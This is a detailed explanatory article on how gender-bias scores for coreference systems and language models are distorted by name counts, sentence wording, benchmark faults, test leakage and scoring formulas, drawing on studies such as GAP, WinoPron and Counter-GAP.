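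It is less clear why feminine passages contain more names. Webster and colleagues noticed that many feminine pronouns in Wikipedia refer to characters in films and television, and plot summaries tend to mention many people. If that is the reason, the extra names come partly from the kinds of articles in which Wikipedia mentions women.

### Weighting the passages

One fix would be to discard passages until the two halves match. Kocijan and colleagues found that matching either the number of names or the position of the correct name would leave about 75% of the test set, and matching both would leave less than 70%. Swapping the genders in each passage would keep them all, but some would then describe men giving birth or give historical figures the wrong sex. Kocijan and colleagues instead kept the real passages and weighted some more heavily than others.

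An invented example shows the idea. Suppose a system gets these results on 100 passages about men and 100 about women:

| | Men: passages | Men: accuracy | Women: passages | Women: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few names | 60 | 90% | 40 | 80% |
| Many names | 40 | 60% | 60 | 50% |

Overall accuracy is 78% for men and 62% for women, a gap of 16 points. Among easy passages alone, or hard passages alone, the gap is only 10 points. The other 6 points arise because more of the women's passages are crowded and therefore hard. Weighting the passages removes this effect. Each of the 60 easy passages about men gets a weight of 50/60 and each of the 40 hard ones gets 50/40, with the two weights swapped for women. All four groups then count equally, and accuracy becomes 75% for men and 65% for women, a gap of 10 points.

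Kocijan and colleagues apply this to many groups at once. Each passage *i* gets a weight *wᵢ* of zero or more, and the weights average 1. The masculine passages must have the same total weight as the feminine ones. For every *k*, the masculine and feminine totals must also match among passages with exactly *k* names, and among passages in which the correct name is the *k*-th closest to the pronoun.

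Many sets of weights meet these conditions, including some terrible ones. In the invented example, one easy passage about a man could get a weight of 50 and the other 59 a weight of zero. The groups would still balance, but the result for men on easy passages would depend on a single answer. Kocijan and colleagues want weights that disturb the score as little as possible for reasons other than names and distance. They consider any set of passages that a system might get right and ask how far the weights could move its accuracy in the worst case, which occurs when the set consists of the heaviest passages or the lightest ones. Adding up these worst cases for sets of every size gives a quantity to minimise:

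*the sum of max(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all pairs of passages of the same gender*

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the difference between them. The total weight for each gender is fixed, so minimising this quantity means making the weights differ as little as the balance conditions allow.

The conditions are all linear, meaning that they involve only sums of weights, but the maximum is not. The standard method is to add a variable *mᵢⱼ* for each pair, require it to be at least as large as both *wᵢ* and *wⱼ*, and minimise the sum of these variables. Each variable then equals the larger of its two weights. The result is a linear program, which ordinary software can solve.

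This table gives the ratios of the gender-blind programs under different weights:

| Program picks | No weights | Weights for number of names | Weights for distance | Weights for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random name | 0.849 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 1.000 |
| The nearest name | 0.776 | 0.804 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The second-nearest name | 0.882 | 0.920 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The third-nearest name | 1.347 | 1.266 | 1.010 | 1.006 |

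The last column is close to 1 by design, so it is mainly a check that the calculation worked. Weighting for one property also moved the ratios affected by the other closer to 1, which is more informative. Correcting for distance, for example, raised the random guesser's ratio from 0.849 to 0.899. The two imbalances evidently overlap, and correcting one did not worsen the other.

These results use the names marked by hand. With names found by software, the random guesser's unweighted ratio was 0.870 for one program and 0.907 for another. *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues, 2019) tested several name-finding programs on 139 years of American baby names and found that they failed to recognise a larger share of female names than male names as people. If the software misses a name, the passage becomes easier when that name was a wrong answer and impossible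 when it was the right one. A rule that ignores gender can therefore still give a skewed result if it relies on such software.

A weakness of the weighting is that some weights are very large. Passages with very many names, or with the correct name very far from the pronoun, are rare and often mostly about one gender, so the few about the other gender need large weights to balance them. The ten largest weights average 6.29, and the nine largest all belong to masculine passages. The largest is 9.72, so one answer can change a system's accuracy on masculine passages by about a percentage point. Fewer than 1% of the passages get a weight of zero, and many of those are family trees or cast lists.

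Kocijan and colleagues therefore made a trimmed version without passages that had more than 15 names or in which the correct name was the fifth closest or further. This left 1,670 passages, and the ten largest weights fell to an average of 3.3. They recommend the trimmed score because it depends less on a few odd passages. But it can't detect a system that fails women mainly in passages with very many names, because those passages were removed.

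### What happened to real systems

Kocijan and colleagues then rescored 16 coreference models. These six show the range of results:

| Model | No weights | Weighted | Weighted and trimmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| BERT, trained on WikiCREM | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| BERT, trained on GAP | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| SpanBERT-large | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent network with adversarial training | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
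| Referential Reader | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

No model's score changed by more than 0.03 with the full weights or 0.02 with the trimmed ones. If the extra names had caused most of the gap, weighting should have moved the scores towards 1. With the full weights, three of the 16 models moved closer to 1, seven moved further away and six didn't change at two decimal places. SpanBERT-large, the most accurate model, went from 0.94 to 0.93. The artefact was large enough to make a random guesser look biased, but it explains little of the gap in real systems.

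The likely reason is that a good system can rule out most of the wrong names, whereas a random guesser's accuracy depends entirely on how many names there are. Kocijan and colleagues observe that the better models' results tended to change less. They also report larger changes for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and can lose information about earlier names, than for transformers such as BERT, which can compare distant words directly.

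Results from a 2019 competition also support this. Entrants were told which two names were the candidates, so other names in the passage were no longer possible answers. Kocijan and colleagues left the entries out of their comparison for that reason. *Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns Shared Task* (Attree, 2019) describes the winning system, a single version of which had an F1 of 92.5% and a ratio of 0.97 on the standard split. So a small gap remained even without the extra names. Attree also estimated human performance by correcting obvious mistakes in the crowd workers' labels, and got a ratio of 0.99. This rough figure suggests that people find the two halves about equally hard.

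The remaining gaps may still have causes other than gender. The weights account for only two properties that Kocijan and colleagues chose to measure, and the researchers say that others may be unbalanced too. Sentence structure or subject matter could still make feminine passages harder for SpanBERT.

### BUG, a larger collection

BUG, Levy and colleagues' collection of natural sentences about occupations, differs from GAP in that grammar determines whom each pronoun refers to. If an officer "distinguished herself", for example, "herself" must refer to the officer. Levy and colleagues searched for sentences with grammatical patterns like this one, so they did not need people to label every sentence. This let them make BUG more than 24 times the size of GAP.

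Using a pattern to label sentences produces some wrong labels. Seventeen people checked about 1,700 sentences and found 85% of them correct. In one mistake, the pattern linked "her" to the physician in "a physician who respects her autonomy", although "her" meant the patient. In another sentence, a captain ordered "her crew" to abandon ship, where "her" could mean the captain or the ship. English speakers call ships "she" but seldom "he", so this kind of mistake mostly affects sentences with feminine pronouns.

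Levy and colleagues also kept the gender imbalance they found, about 82,000 masculine pronouns to 26,000 feminine ones, and published a balanced subset of 25,844 sentences alongside the full set. On the human-checked sentences, SpanBERT scored 10.2 points higher with masculine pronouns than with feminine ones, a larger gap than the 6.0 points between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Extra training on anti-stereotypical sentences cut the gender gap to 5.8 points.

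Levy and colleagues considered the problem that Kocijan and colleagues had found in GAP, a difference between sentences about women and sentences about men. They report that the pronoun is on average 6.4 words from the occupation in stereotypical sentences and 6.3 in anti-stereotypical ones, and say this eases the concern. It eases the concern about distance for the 6.0-point gap, which compares those two groups, but not for the 10.2-point gap, which compares sentences about women with sentences about men. Distance also does not measure how many other people a sentence mentions.

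Later models show much larger gender gaps on BUG than on GAP. *DR.GAP* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four open language models before applying its method for reducing bias, and found gaps of 1.3 to 5.5 on GAP and 10.4 to 11.8 on BUG. For QwQ-32B, the gap was 1.3 on GAP and 11.1 on BUG. The models may handle occupations less evenly than names, or BUG's feminine sentences may be harder or more often mislabelled. Running a few gender-blind rules on BUG, as Kocijan and colleagues did on GAP, would help separate these explanations.

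### What should count as part of the bias

Balancing everything that differs between sentences about women and men could remove the bias along with the artefacts. Kocijan and colleagues give the example of words missing from a system's vocabulary. If the developers built the vocabulary from text that was mostly about men, passages about women will contain more unfamiliar words, and the system will do worse on them. Weighting the test to equalise unfamiliar words would hide this bias, which the test should detect. This is one reason Kocijan and colleagues wanted weights that change other properties as little as possible.

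*Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) examines translation in languages where the word for a profession has a masculine and a feminine form. The more often a form appeared in the training text, the better the system predicted its gender. The software tended to split feminine forms into more pieces for processing, but this made little difference once the paper accounted for how common each form was.

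An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, asked a similar question about first names. They gave language models multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, in which the person's name should not affect the answer, and recorded which wrong answers the models chose for each of 686 names. BERT keeps "Nancy" whole but splits less common names into pieces, and male names and white Americans' names are more often kept whole. The number of pieces affected BERT's mistakes, but in most comparisons so did gender and race, even among names with the same number of pieces. An and Rudinger add that if splitting had been the main cause, it might have suggested a technical fix but would not have settled whether the models were fair.

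The number of names in a passage is the same for every system, but whether a word is unfamiliar depends on the text a system's developers chose, and they could have chosen differently. When testing whether a system itself treats women and men differently, it therefore makes sense to balance the number of names but not the number of unfamiliar words.

For other purposes, the score should include even the effect of the number of names. Suppose a company uses a coreference system to extract facts about people from Wikipedia. If passages about women contain more names and the system makes more mistakes on such passages, the company's database will have more mistakes about women. The unweighted score better reflects that disparity, whatever its cause.

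Researchers who study Wikipedia itself face the same choice. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2021) compared biographies of women and men. At first the words most typical of men's biographies included "season", "League" and "club", because Wikipedia has more male athletes. The researchers then matched each woman with a man who shared as many of her Wikipedia categories as possible, such as nationality and occupation, and words like "himself" and "wife" replaced the sports words. Earlier studies had found that women's articles were longer than men's. In the matched pairs they were shorter, averaging 669 words against 792, though the researchers had also restricted the sample to living people and left out unfinished articles. Matching on occupation is right for studying how editors write about comparable people, but it would hide the shortage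 of women athletes in a study of whom editors write about.

Balancing a test set can reverse a conclusion about bias. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, trained a program to guess people's occupations from their biographies and tested it on the original mix of people and on versions with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. They measured precision, which for nurses is the share of people labelled as nurses who are nurses. In the original mix, the more women an occupation had in the training data, the more the precision gap favoured women (a correlation of 0.71). In the balanced versions, the correlation was −0.80 or −0.89. This is probably because over 90% of the nurses were women, so a program that labelled too many women as nurses was still usually right in the original mix. With equal numbers of male and female nurses, the same tendency produced more mistakes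 about women. Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets for measuring bias in a model, and here balancing revealed a tendency that the original mix hid. But the original mix better reflects what users would experience if the program classified people similar to those in the data. Differences in the mix of cases also complicate comparisons of error rates in medicine and lending.

For coreference, swapping the genders in a real passage avoids part of this dilemma. Both versions have the same number of names at the same distances, but the comparison still includes the effect of any names or words that are rarer in the training text because they refer to women. *Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) uses this method on passages from fiction, where changing a character's gender seldom contradicts a historical fact.

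## How the wording of test sentences changes the score

The score depends on which sentences the researchers wrote, even when the two versions of each sentence differ only in the pronoun. Researchers can measure this effect by rewording the whole test in ways unrelated to gender, making the same change to the "he" and "she" versions of each sentence. If the score mainly measures gender bias, the rewording should change it very little.

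Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, tried this on Winogender. One sentence begins "The engineer informed the client that he would need to make all future payments", and "he" is the client. Their rewordings included these:

| Change | New wording |
| --- | --- |
| Added clause | "The engineer, who just returned from the beach, informed the client ..." |
| Added adjective | "The cruel engineer informed the client ..." |
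| Synonym | "... all upcoming payments ..." |

A reader will still take "he" to be the client in every version. Selvam and colleagues ran five models on the original test and on seven reworded versions. SpanBERT and Longformer are coreference systems here, and the other three models are different sizes of UnifiedQA, which answers multiple-choice questions about whom the pronoun refers to. The bias score is the percentage of he/she pairs in which the model's answer changes. The table gives five of the seven rewordings:

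| Wording | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large | Longformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5.8 | 5.8 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 9.2 |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.5 | 5.5 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| Clause after the other person | 10.3 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 15.8 | 8.8 |
| Adjective before the occupation | 8.2 | 5.3 | 16.1 | 17.3 | 6.9 |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.9 | 5.4 | 15.6 | 25.5 | 9.8 |
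| Synonyms | 7.9 | 7.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 | 12.1 |

SpanBERT and the small UnifiedQA have the same score on the original sentences, although the paper's text puts SpanBERT ahead. SpanBERT looks less biased than the small UnifiedQA when the clause follows the occupation, and more biased when it follows the other person. The large UnifiedQA goes from slightly less biased than the base version to much more biased when an adjective follows the occupation, a ten-point rise that the paper's text describes as a fall.

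Some of these score changes come from only a few sentences. Winogender has 240 he/she pairs, so SpanBERT's rise from 5.8% to 7.9% with synonyms is a rise from 14 pairs to 19. Larger differences between models were more consistent. The base and large UnifiedQA models changed their answers more often than the other three models in all eight versions of the test.

The adjectives are also a doubtful choice for a gender-neutral change. The list of 33 includes "beautiful", "gentle", "strong" and "aggressive", which carry gender stereotypes of their own, so a model that reacts to them may be showing real bias. The clauses about returning from the beach or going to a restaurant are a fairer test. One of them still raised the large UnifiedQA model's score by eight points.

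### Rewording other bias tests

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, found similar problems in four tasks other than coreference, using the language model RoBERTa. For sentiment analysis, in which a model judges whether a text is positive or negative, they made 40 rewordings of seven templates, for example changing "a situation makes someone feel an emotion" to "someone feels an emotion because of a situation". Thirteen rewordings changed the conclusion about whether the model rated sentences about men or women more positively. In nine of these, a significant difference stopped being significant, which can happen after a small change in the scores, but one rewording reversed the direction of the bias.

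A fill-in-the-blank task gave even less stable results. With the template "[person] is [trait]", the model associated 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. A result from any one of these templates is therefore a poor guide to the model's general associations.

A score may also change because the new wording exposes a different weakness in the model. Selvam and colleagues reworded a test in which a model reads that a doctor bought a bagel and decides whether it follows that a man bought one. The right answer is "neutral", because the first sentence doesn't settle the matter, and a lower share of neutral answers counts as more bias. When they changed "bought" to "did not buy" in both sentences, the share for one older model fell from 41.6% to 13.4%. They call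 this a reduction in bias, although by their own definition it is an increase. The model may simply have handled "not" badly, but the test counts every such mistake as a gender stereotype.

### How a preference for the nearer person can look like gender bias

Coreference systems may tend to link a pronoun to a person mentioned close to it. If this tendency is equally strong for "he" and "she", it can't by itself make a system's answers differ between the two pronouns, but it can determine whether a slight gender preference affects the score.

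Suppose a system gives the engineer and the client a score each and picks the higher one. Let *m* be the client's lead from everything except gender, including position. The system also associates engineers with men, so "he" reduces the client's lead by *g* and "she" increases it by *g*:

*client's lead with "he" = m − g*

*client's lead with "she" = m + g*

The system's answer changes with the pronoun only if *m* lies between −*g* and *g*. If *g* is 1 and *m* is 0.5, the client's lead is −0.5 for "he" and 1.5 for "she", so the system picks the engineer for "he" and the client for "she". Adding a clause after "the engineer" puts the engineer further from the pronoun. If this raises *m* to 1.5, the leads become 0.5 and 2.5, and the system picks the client both times. The pair no longer counts as biased, even though the system associates engineers with men as strongly as before.

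The preference may also be stronger for one pronoun than the other. Selvam and colleagues describe a system that tends to link "she" to whoever is mentioned nearby, and another that tends to link "he" to the person someone "warned". Either system could change its answer when the pronoun changes, even if it doesn't associate any occupation with men or women, and Winogender would still count the change as occupational bias.

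This weakens the claim that a bad score on Winogender proves bias. A changed answer proves that the output depends on the pronoun, which may matter to the person the software misreads, whatever the reason, but not that the system associates the occupation with a gender. Rudinger and colleagues' correlations are better evidence of that association, because there is no obvious reason why a tendency to choose people mentioned near the pronoun would track the share of women in 60 occupations.

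### WinoPron's repairs

*WINOPRON* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) identifies faults in Winogender's sentences and presents a larger, corrected test. One fault was an uneven mix of grammatical cases. Of Winogender's 120 templates, 89 use the nominative ("he", "she"), 27 the possessive ("his", "her") and only 4 the accusative ("him", "her"). WinoPron has 120 templates for each case.

Some pairs of templates were also not parallel. The two sentences about an occupation should be identical up to the pronoun, so that only the ending shows whom it refers to. But in one pair, one sentence has the counselor tell the patient about a duty to report certain issues, and the other has the patient tell the counselor about a history of substance abuse. The pronoun in both sentences refers to the person mentioned first, so a program that always picks that person gets both right. In the corrected pair,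 the counselor speaks in both sentences, and the same program gets only one right.

Finally, 17% of the templates needed changes to fit "they", since "he was" becomes "they were". Gautam and colleagues rewrote these so that only the pronoun varies. They also added "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun, which brought the total to 1,440 sentences. An independent annotator judged that every sentence was grammatical and that 98.2% had one clear and correct answer.

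All nine systems they tested did worse on WinoPron than on Winogender, with an average fall in F1 of 10 points. Much of this comes from the added pronouns and cases. The paper's separate scores for each pronoun and case allow a rough calculation:

| Test | Average F1 of the nine systems |
| --- | --- |
| Winogender | 80.4 |
| WinoPron | 70.4 |
| WinoPron without "xe" | 72.8 |
| WinoPron with Winogender's mix of cases | 75.0 |

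Leaving out "xe" recovers 2.4 points, and restoring the old mix of cases recovers 4.7. If the two effects simply add up, they explain about 7 of the 10 points, leaving about 3 for the repaired sentences and any other differences between the tests. This split is approximate, because F1 scores do not average exactly and the effects may overlap. It also varies by system. LingMess, a dedicated coreference system, fell by 21 points, nearly half of them due to "xe", on which its F1 was only 8.5.

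Every system did worst on accusative pronouns. The largest version of FLAN-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions, got 96.3% right with nominative pronouns and 78.6% with accusative ones. Gautam and colleagues suggest this is partly because "him" is about half as common as "he" or "his" in large collections of training text.

The measured biases also changed with the pronoun's grammatical case. For SpanBERT-large, none of the occupations that showed a bias with the nominative "she" showed one with the accusative "her". The smaller SpanBERT-base linked "them" to managers too readily and "their" not readily enough, which is hard to explain as a stereotype about managers. Each occupation and case has only one pair of templates, so quirks of individual sentences may be responsible.

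### Separating inability from bias

A system may link a pronoun to the wrong person because of a bias or because it can't do the task. To separate the two, Gautam and colleagues look at both sentences of a pair together. In one pair, a cashier tells a customer either that "his card was declined" or that "his shift ended soon". The procedure has three steps:

1. Keep the pairs in which the system links the pronoun to one of the two people at all.
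2. Of these, keep the pairs that it gets entirely right with at least one set of pronouns, such as "his".
3. Count the pairs in which it links another pronoun, such as "her", to the same person in both sentences.

If the system picks the customer for "her" both times, this counts as a negative bias between "her" and cashiers. If it picks the cashier both times, the bias is positive. The score for "her" is the share of the remaining pairs that show either bias. By this measure, SpanBERT-base was more biased than SpanBERT-large.

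The procedure removes pairs that a system fails with every pronoun, but it keeps pairs that the system gets right by chance. A program that flipped a coin for each sentence would get both sentences in a pair right a quarter of the time. With four sets of pronouns, it would succeed with at least one of them in 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, of pairs. Among these pairs, it would seem biased on any given pronoun about 42% of the time, even though it ignores pronouns.

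SpanBERT-base was right with all four sets of pronouns on half of the templates, compared with about 6% for guessing, so it was not simply guessing. But with a given pronoun, it got both sentences of a pair right only 24% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Its higher bias score may therefore partly reflect weaker ability.

WinoPron also tests systems on simpler sentences that mention only one person. LingMess had an F1 of just 2.2 on "xe" in these sentences. The system had no other person to choose, so it was failing to treat "xe" as a pronoun for a person, which is a different fault from preferring the wrong occupation.

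### Faulty sentences and disputed labels

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) had already examined Winogender, WinoBias and two tests for language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Four of the researchers read all 120 Winogender templates and random samples of 100 items from the other tests. They found no fault in 58% of the Winogender templates, 38% of the WinoBias sentences whose pronouns can be resolved by grammar alone, and 22% of those that require world knowledge. For StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the figure was between 0% and 6%.

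The title comes from a StereoSet item that is supposed to test for a racial stereotype. The item starts with a misspelled remark about liking Norwegian salmon and continues with an exchange student who is a star at either football or art and drama. A model's preference for one of these would not clearly reveal any stereotype about race.

The coreference tests had subtler faults. In the WinoBias sentence "The supervisor berated the accountant for failure to adhere to her protocol", the official answer is the accountant, but the protocol could easily be the supervisor's. In another, a laborer persuades a clerk to give up "because he was stronger", which mixes a stereotype about strength with one about jobs. Winogender's "homeowner" is meant to have no gender association, but Blodgett and colleagues thought it had one. Blodgett and colleagues did not measure how much each fault affects the scores.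 A spelling mistake that appears in both versions of a sentence may have little effect, while a wrong label causes a correct answer to be scored as an error.

Sometimes two datasets label the same text differently because they define coreference differently. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Olteanu and colleagues, 2023) compared seven datasets. In "he is the teacher", PreCo annotators link "he" and "the teacher", but OntoNotes annotators do not. The datasets also differ in how they treat general expressions such as "trees".

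Porada and colleagues trained one copy of LingMess on OntoNotes and another on PreCo, then tested both on OntoNotes. On general expressions, the OntoNotes copy had an F1 of 54.1 and the PreCo copy had an F1 of 14.0. The PreCo copy also labelled 1,158 mentions in phrases like "he is the teacher" as coreferring, in line with its training, and lost points because very few of them are labelled that way in OntoNotes. The ranking of systems could also change with the dataset. LinkAppend beat LingMess on four of five further datasets but lost on LitBank, a collection of literary texts in which only certain kinds of mention are labelled.

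The study did not compare results by gender. But if articles introduced women more often than men with phrases like "she is the company's president", a system trained under one definition and tested under another could show a gender gap caused by the labelling rules.

### Newer language models

Recent studies have found that language models are still sensitive to wording. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, added mistakes typical of people learning English to WinoBias, with identical mistakes in both sentences of each pair. The table gives the gap in accuracy between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences for three of their five models:

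| Model | No errors | Errors in about 10% of words | Errors in about 30% of words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 30.7 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 16.0 | 18.5 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 9.2 | 12.2 |

Learners typically make errors in 10% to 20% of words, so the middle column is realistic. Marcuzzi and colleagues attribute the increase to a greater reliance on stereotypes when errors make a sentence harder to understand.

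These results show a weakness in the logic of rewording tests. The writing errors have nothing to do with gender, yet the higher score is probably real, because people who make such errors would get more stereotyped answers. Different wordings can therefore each give an accurate score, but only for that kind of text. Researchers who report only the score for sentences without errors may underestimate the bias that many users encounter.

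Instructions and worked examples in the prompt also affect the results. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, adding an instruction to complete the text changed between 9% and 32% of reward models' decisions on individual Winogender items. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) reports a WinoBias experiment in which a model called MST-7B gave 56% male and 35% female answers on Type 1 sentences when the prompt included two worked examples. With four examples, it gave 29% male and 64% female answers. The paper describes the second result as more balanced, although the gap is wider and in the opposite direction.

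Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models to continue texts about people with features such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. For most models, pronoun probabilities changed by about 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Prompts that looked more like a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Part of this is reasonable, since asking for a "gendered pronoun" is different from asking for any word that comes to mind. But Gao and Kreiss also found that small changes to the prompts of earlier studies often shifted or reversed the measured bias.

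In German, articles and nouns usually show a person's gender, as pronouns do, which should make it easier to choose the right pronoun. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) gave seven models a sentence that introduced, say, a female vet as "sie" ("she"), and then a sentence about the vet with the pronoun missing. The models almost always filled the gap correctly with "er" ("he") or "sie". Their accuracy fell sharply when the test included added sentences about someone else with a different pronoun, and in most of their mistakes they used that person's pronoun.

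Overall accuracy was 66.5% for "er" and 63.2% for "sie", not a statistically significant difference. Biases about occupations were again inconsistent and did not correlate significantly between grammatical cases of the same pronoun. In the accusative, models used the masculine pronoun too often for hairdressers and the feminine one too often for brokers, the opposite of the usual stereotypes.

Training models to reason step by step helps somewhat. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six open models with versions trained on reasoning produced by DeepSeek-R1, mostly about mathematics, code and logic. Accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms across six pronoun tests, including WinoPron, but it remained only slightly above chance on the harder tests, and a single distracting sentence still lowered it. The language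 models in the German study and in Gautam's had at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Test sentences in the training data

Rewording can also help detect leakage, which happens when test sentences end up in a model's training data. A model that has memorised Winogender should do better on the original sentences than on new ones of equal difficulty. The second-largest FLAN-T5 model scored 97.4 on Winogender and 89.0 on WinoPron, which fits this pattern. But this is weak evidence of leakage, because the different mix of cases accounts for about half of the fall, and LingMess's score fell much further.

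To keep WinoPron out of training data, Gautam and colleagues do not publish it as plain text, and they avoided testing models whose providers might store the sentences. They still advise caution about results from models trained on data after August 2024. This applies to the DeepSeek-trained models in Gautam's later study, though those models score so close to chance that they are unlikely to have memorised many answers.

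GRUFF's templates can produce over seven million items, so memorising individual items is less useful, but a model could still learn the templates. A more direct check for leakage of test sentences into training data would compare models trained before and after a test's publication, on the published sentences and on new ones with the same mix of cases and the same difficulty. Leakage should raise only the later models' scores, and only on the published sentences.

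## How the scoring formula can hide or create a gap

The same answers to the same test sentences can produce different bias scores, depending on the formula. Some formulas give a score of zero to a system that treats women and men differently in every passage, and others give a large score to a system that ignores gender.

### Opposite biases that cancel

Xie and colleagues describe the first problem in their work on Counter-GAP, the collection of gender-swapped passages from fiction. Each passage has two male and two female characters and comes in four versions. In one original, Tom watches Julia prefer Herbert's company, and when Maria remarks on it, "he told her to mind her own business", where "he" is Tom. In the second version, Tom and Herbert trade places, as do Julia and Maria, so "he" is Herbert. The other two versions swap the genders, so "she" is Maria in one and Julia in the other.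 Three online workers labelled each version, and Xie and colleagues kept a set of four only if the majority answer was the same throughout. After further checks, 1,002 sets remained.

All four versions tell the same story, so gender should make no difference to whether a system gets them right. Suppose a system gets these results on two sets:

| | Masculine versions right | Feminine versions right |
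| --- | --- | --- |
| First set | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Second set | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |

The accuracy gap is zero, although gender decided every result. Xie and colleagues call this bias cancellation. A gap of zero correctly shows that the system makes no more mistakes about women than about men overall, but it hides gender's effect on the output.

Xie and colleagues therefore compare results within each set. Inconsistency across genders is the share of masculine–feminine pairs in which the system gets one version right and the other wrong. Each set has four such pairs. Inconsistency within genders is the same share for pairs of the same gender, of which each set has two. Their bias score is the difference:

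*ΔI = inconsistency across genders − inconsistency within genders*

In the example, inconsistency is 100% across genders and 0% within them, so ΔI is 100%. A set raises ΔI only if the system gets both versions right for one gender and both wrong for the other. A set lowers ΔI by half as much if the system gets exactly one version right for each gender. Any other result leaves ΔI unchanged. For instance, if the system gets three versions right and one wrong, half the cross-gender pairs and half the same-gender pairs are inconsistent.

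Xie and colleagues tested a coreference system built on four language models, with these results in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, masculine | Accuracy, feminine | Accuracy gap | Across genders | Within genders | ΔI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 63.1 | 59.5 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| BERT-large | 72.6 | 72.1 | 0.5 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| SpanBERT-base | 71.4 | 69.1 | 2.3 | 13.6 | 11.1 | 2.5 |
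| SpanBERT-large | 77.3 | 75.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

All four values of ΔI were statistically significant, but BERT-large's accuracy gap was not. A researcher who compared only accuracy would have found no evidence of gender bias in BERT-large.

The choice of formula also affected whether a remedy seemed to work. Xie and colleagues retrained the systems on gender-swapped text with names replaced by codes, much as Zhao and colleagues had done in 2018. For BERT-large, the accuracy gap grew from 0.5 to 3.0 points, while ΔI fell from 2.3 to 1.75. A second method, which swapped men's and women's names instead, lowered ΔI further for every model. For SpanBERT-large, it fell from 1.5 to 0.15.

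### Random mistakes that look like bias

Xie and colleagues subtract the inconsistency within genders because ordinary mistakes also produce mismatched pairs. Suppose a system ignores gender and errs on 10% of sentences, independently of one another. It gets one sentence of a he/she pair right and the other wrong in

*(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%*

of pairs. Its accuracy is 90% for both pronouns, so the accuracy gap is zero apart from chance, but a score that counts mismatched pairs comes out at 18%. If the system erred on 30% of sentences, the score would be 42%, so a less accurate system would look more biased even though neither uses gender. The within-gender control solves this. Two "he" versions would also mismatch 18% of the time, so ΔI would be zero.

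A coreference system usually gives the same answer each time it reads a sentence, so its mistakes aren't random the way coin flips are. Many depend on incidental details, such as which name appears where. Replacing Tom with Herbert shows this sensitivity without changing anyone's gender. In the table above, sensitivity to names accounts for most of the inconsistency, 16.0 of the 20.8 points for BERT-base.

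The same arithmetic explains how ΔI relates to an accuracy gap. Let *p* be the chance that a system gets the masculine version of a passage right and *q* the chance for the feminine version. If its mistakes are independent, the expected inconsistencies are

*across genders: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)*

*within genders: p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)*

and the difference between them is *(p − q)²*. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derive the same relation for language models that recommend medical care. Because of the square, a 10-point difference in the chance of an answer adds only one point to the rate of mismatches.

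ΔI is therefore on a different scale from the accuracy gap. If BERT-base were 3.6 points worse on the feminine version of every passage, its ΔI would be about 0.1 points. Its actual ΔI is 4.8, so gender must make a much larger difference in some passages than in others. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so BERT-large's ΔI of 2.3 means that the average effect of gender, ignoring its direction, is at least 2.3 points. Its accuracy gap is only 0.5 points, so unless chance is responsible, effects in opposite directions must have partly cancelled out.

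Large language models add another source of noise because many of them choose their words partly at random. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a model the same 16 invented patients ten times, with identical wording. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs, ranging from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If one of these models changed 9% of its decisions when researchers changed a patient's sex, that figure would be hard to interpret without the rate for unchanged patients. Even a rate no higher than the one for unchanged patients is weak evidence of fairness, because the square makes a modest effect hard to see.

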